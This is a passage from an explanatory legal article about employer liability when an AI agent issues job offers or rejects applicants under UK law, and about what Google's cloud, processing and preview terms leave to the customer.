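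Neither decision binds an English court, but both support the same conclusion. The company would have a better defence if the agent had offered £520,000, because David would surely have realised it was a mistake. It is much safer to have a person approve every offer, and to state in the advertisement and the agent's emails that only a signed contract is binding.

### What Google's terms leave to the customer

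Google's published terms leave most of this risk with the employer. Its data processing addendum for cloud customers treats Google as a processor that follows the customer's instructions. The standard agreement generally limits Google's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Google promises to defend customers against some intellectual property claims over AI output, but this wouldn't cover David's rejection. These terms divide costs between Google and the employer and don't reduce David's rights against either.

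Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, is stricter than UK law in one respect. It forbids automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm people's rights in high-risk areas, including employment. A company could therefore provide every safeguard that UK law requires and still break Google's rules by letting the agent reject job applicants unsupervised.

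Google makes weaker promises for preview products. It supplies them "as is", and in its standard preview terms it has told customers not to use them for personal data unless its documentation or a written notice allows it. Companies testing the October agent may have signed different terms. While the agent is in preview, the company should get Google's written permission before letting it read any applications.
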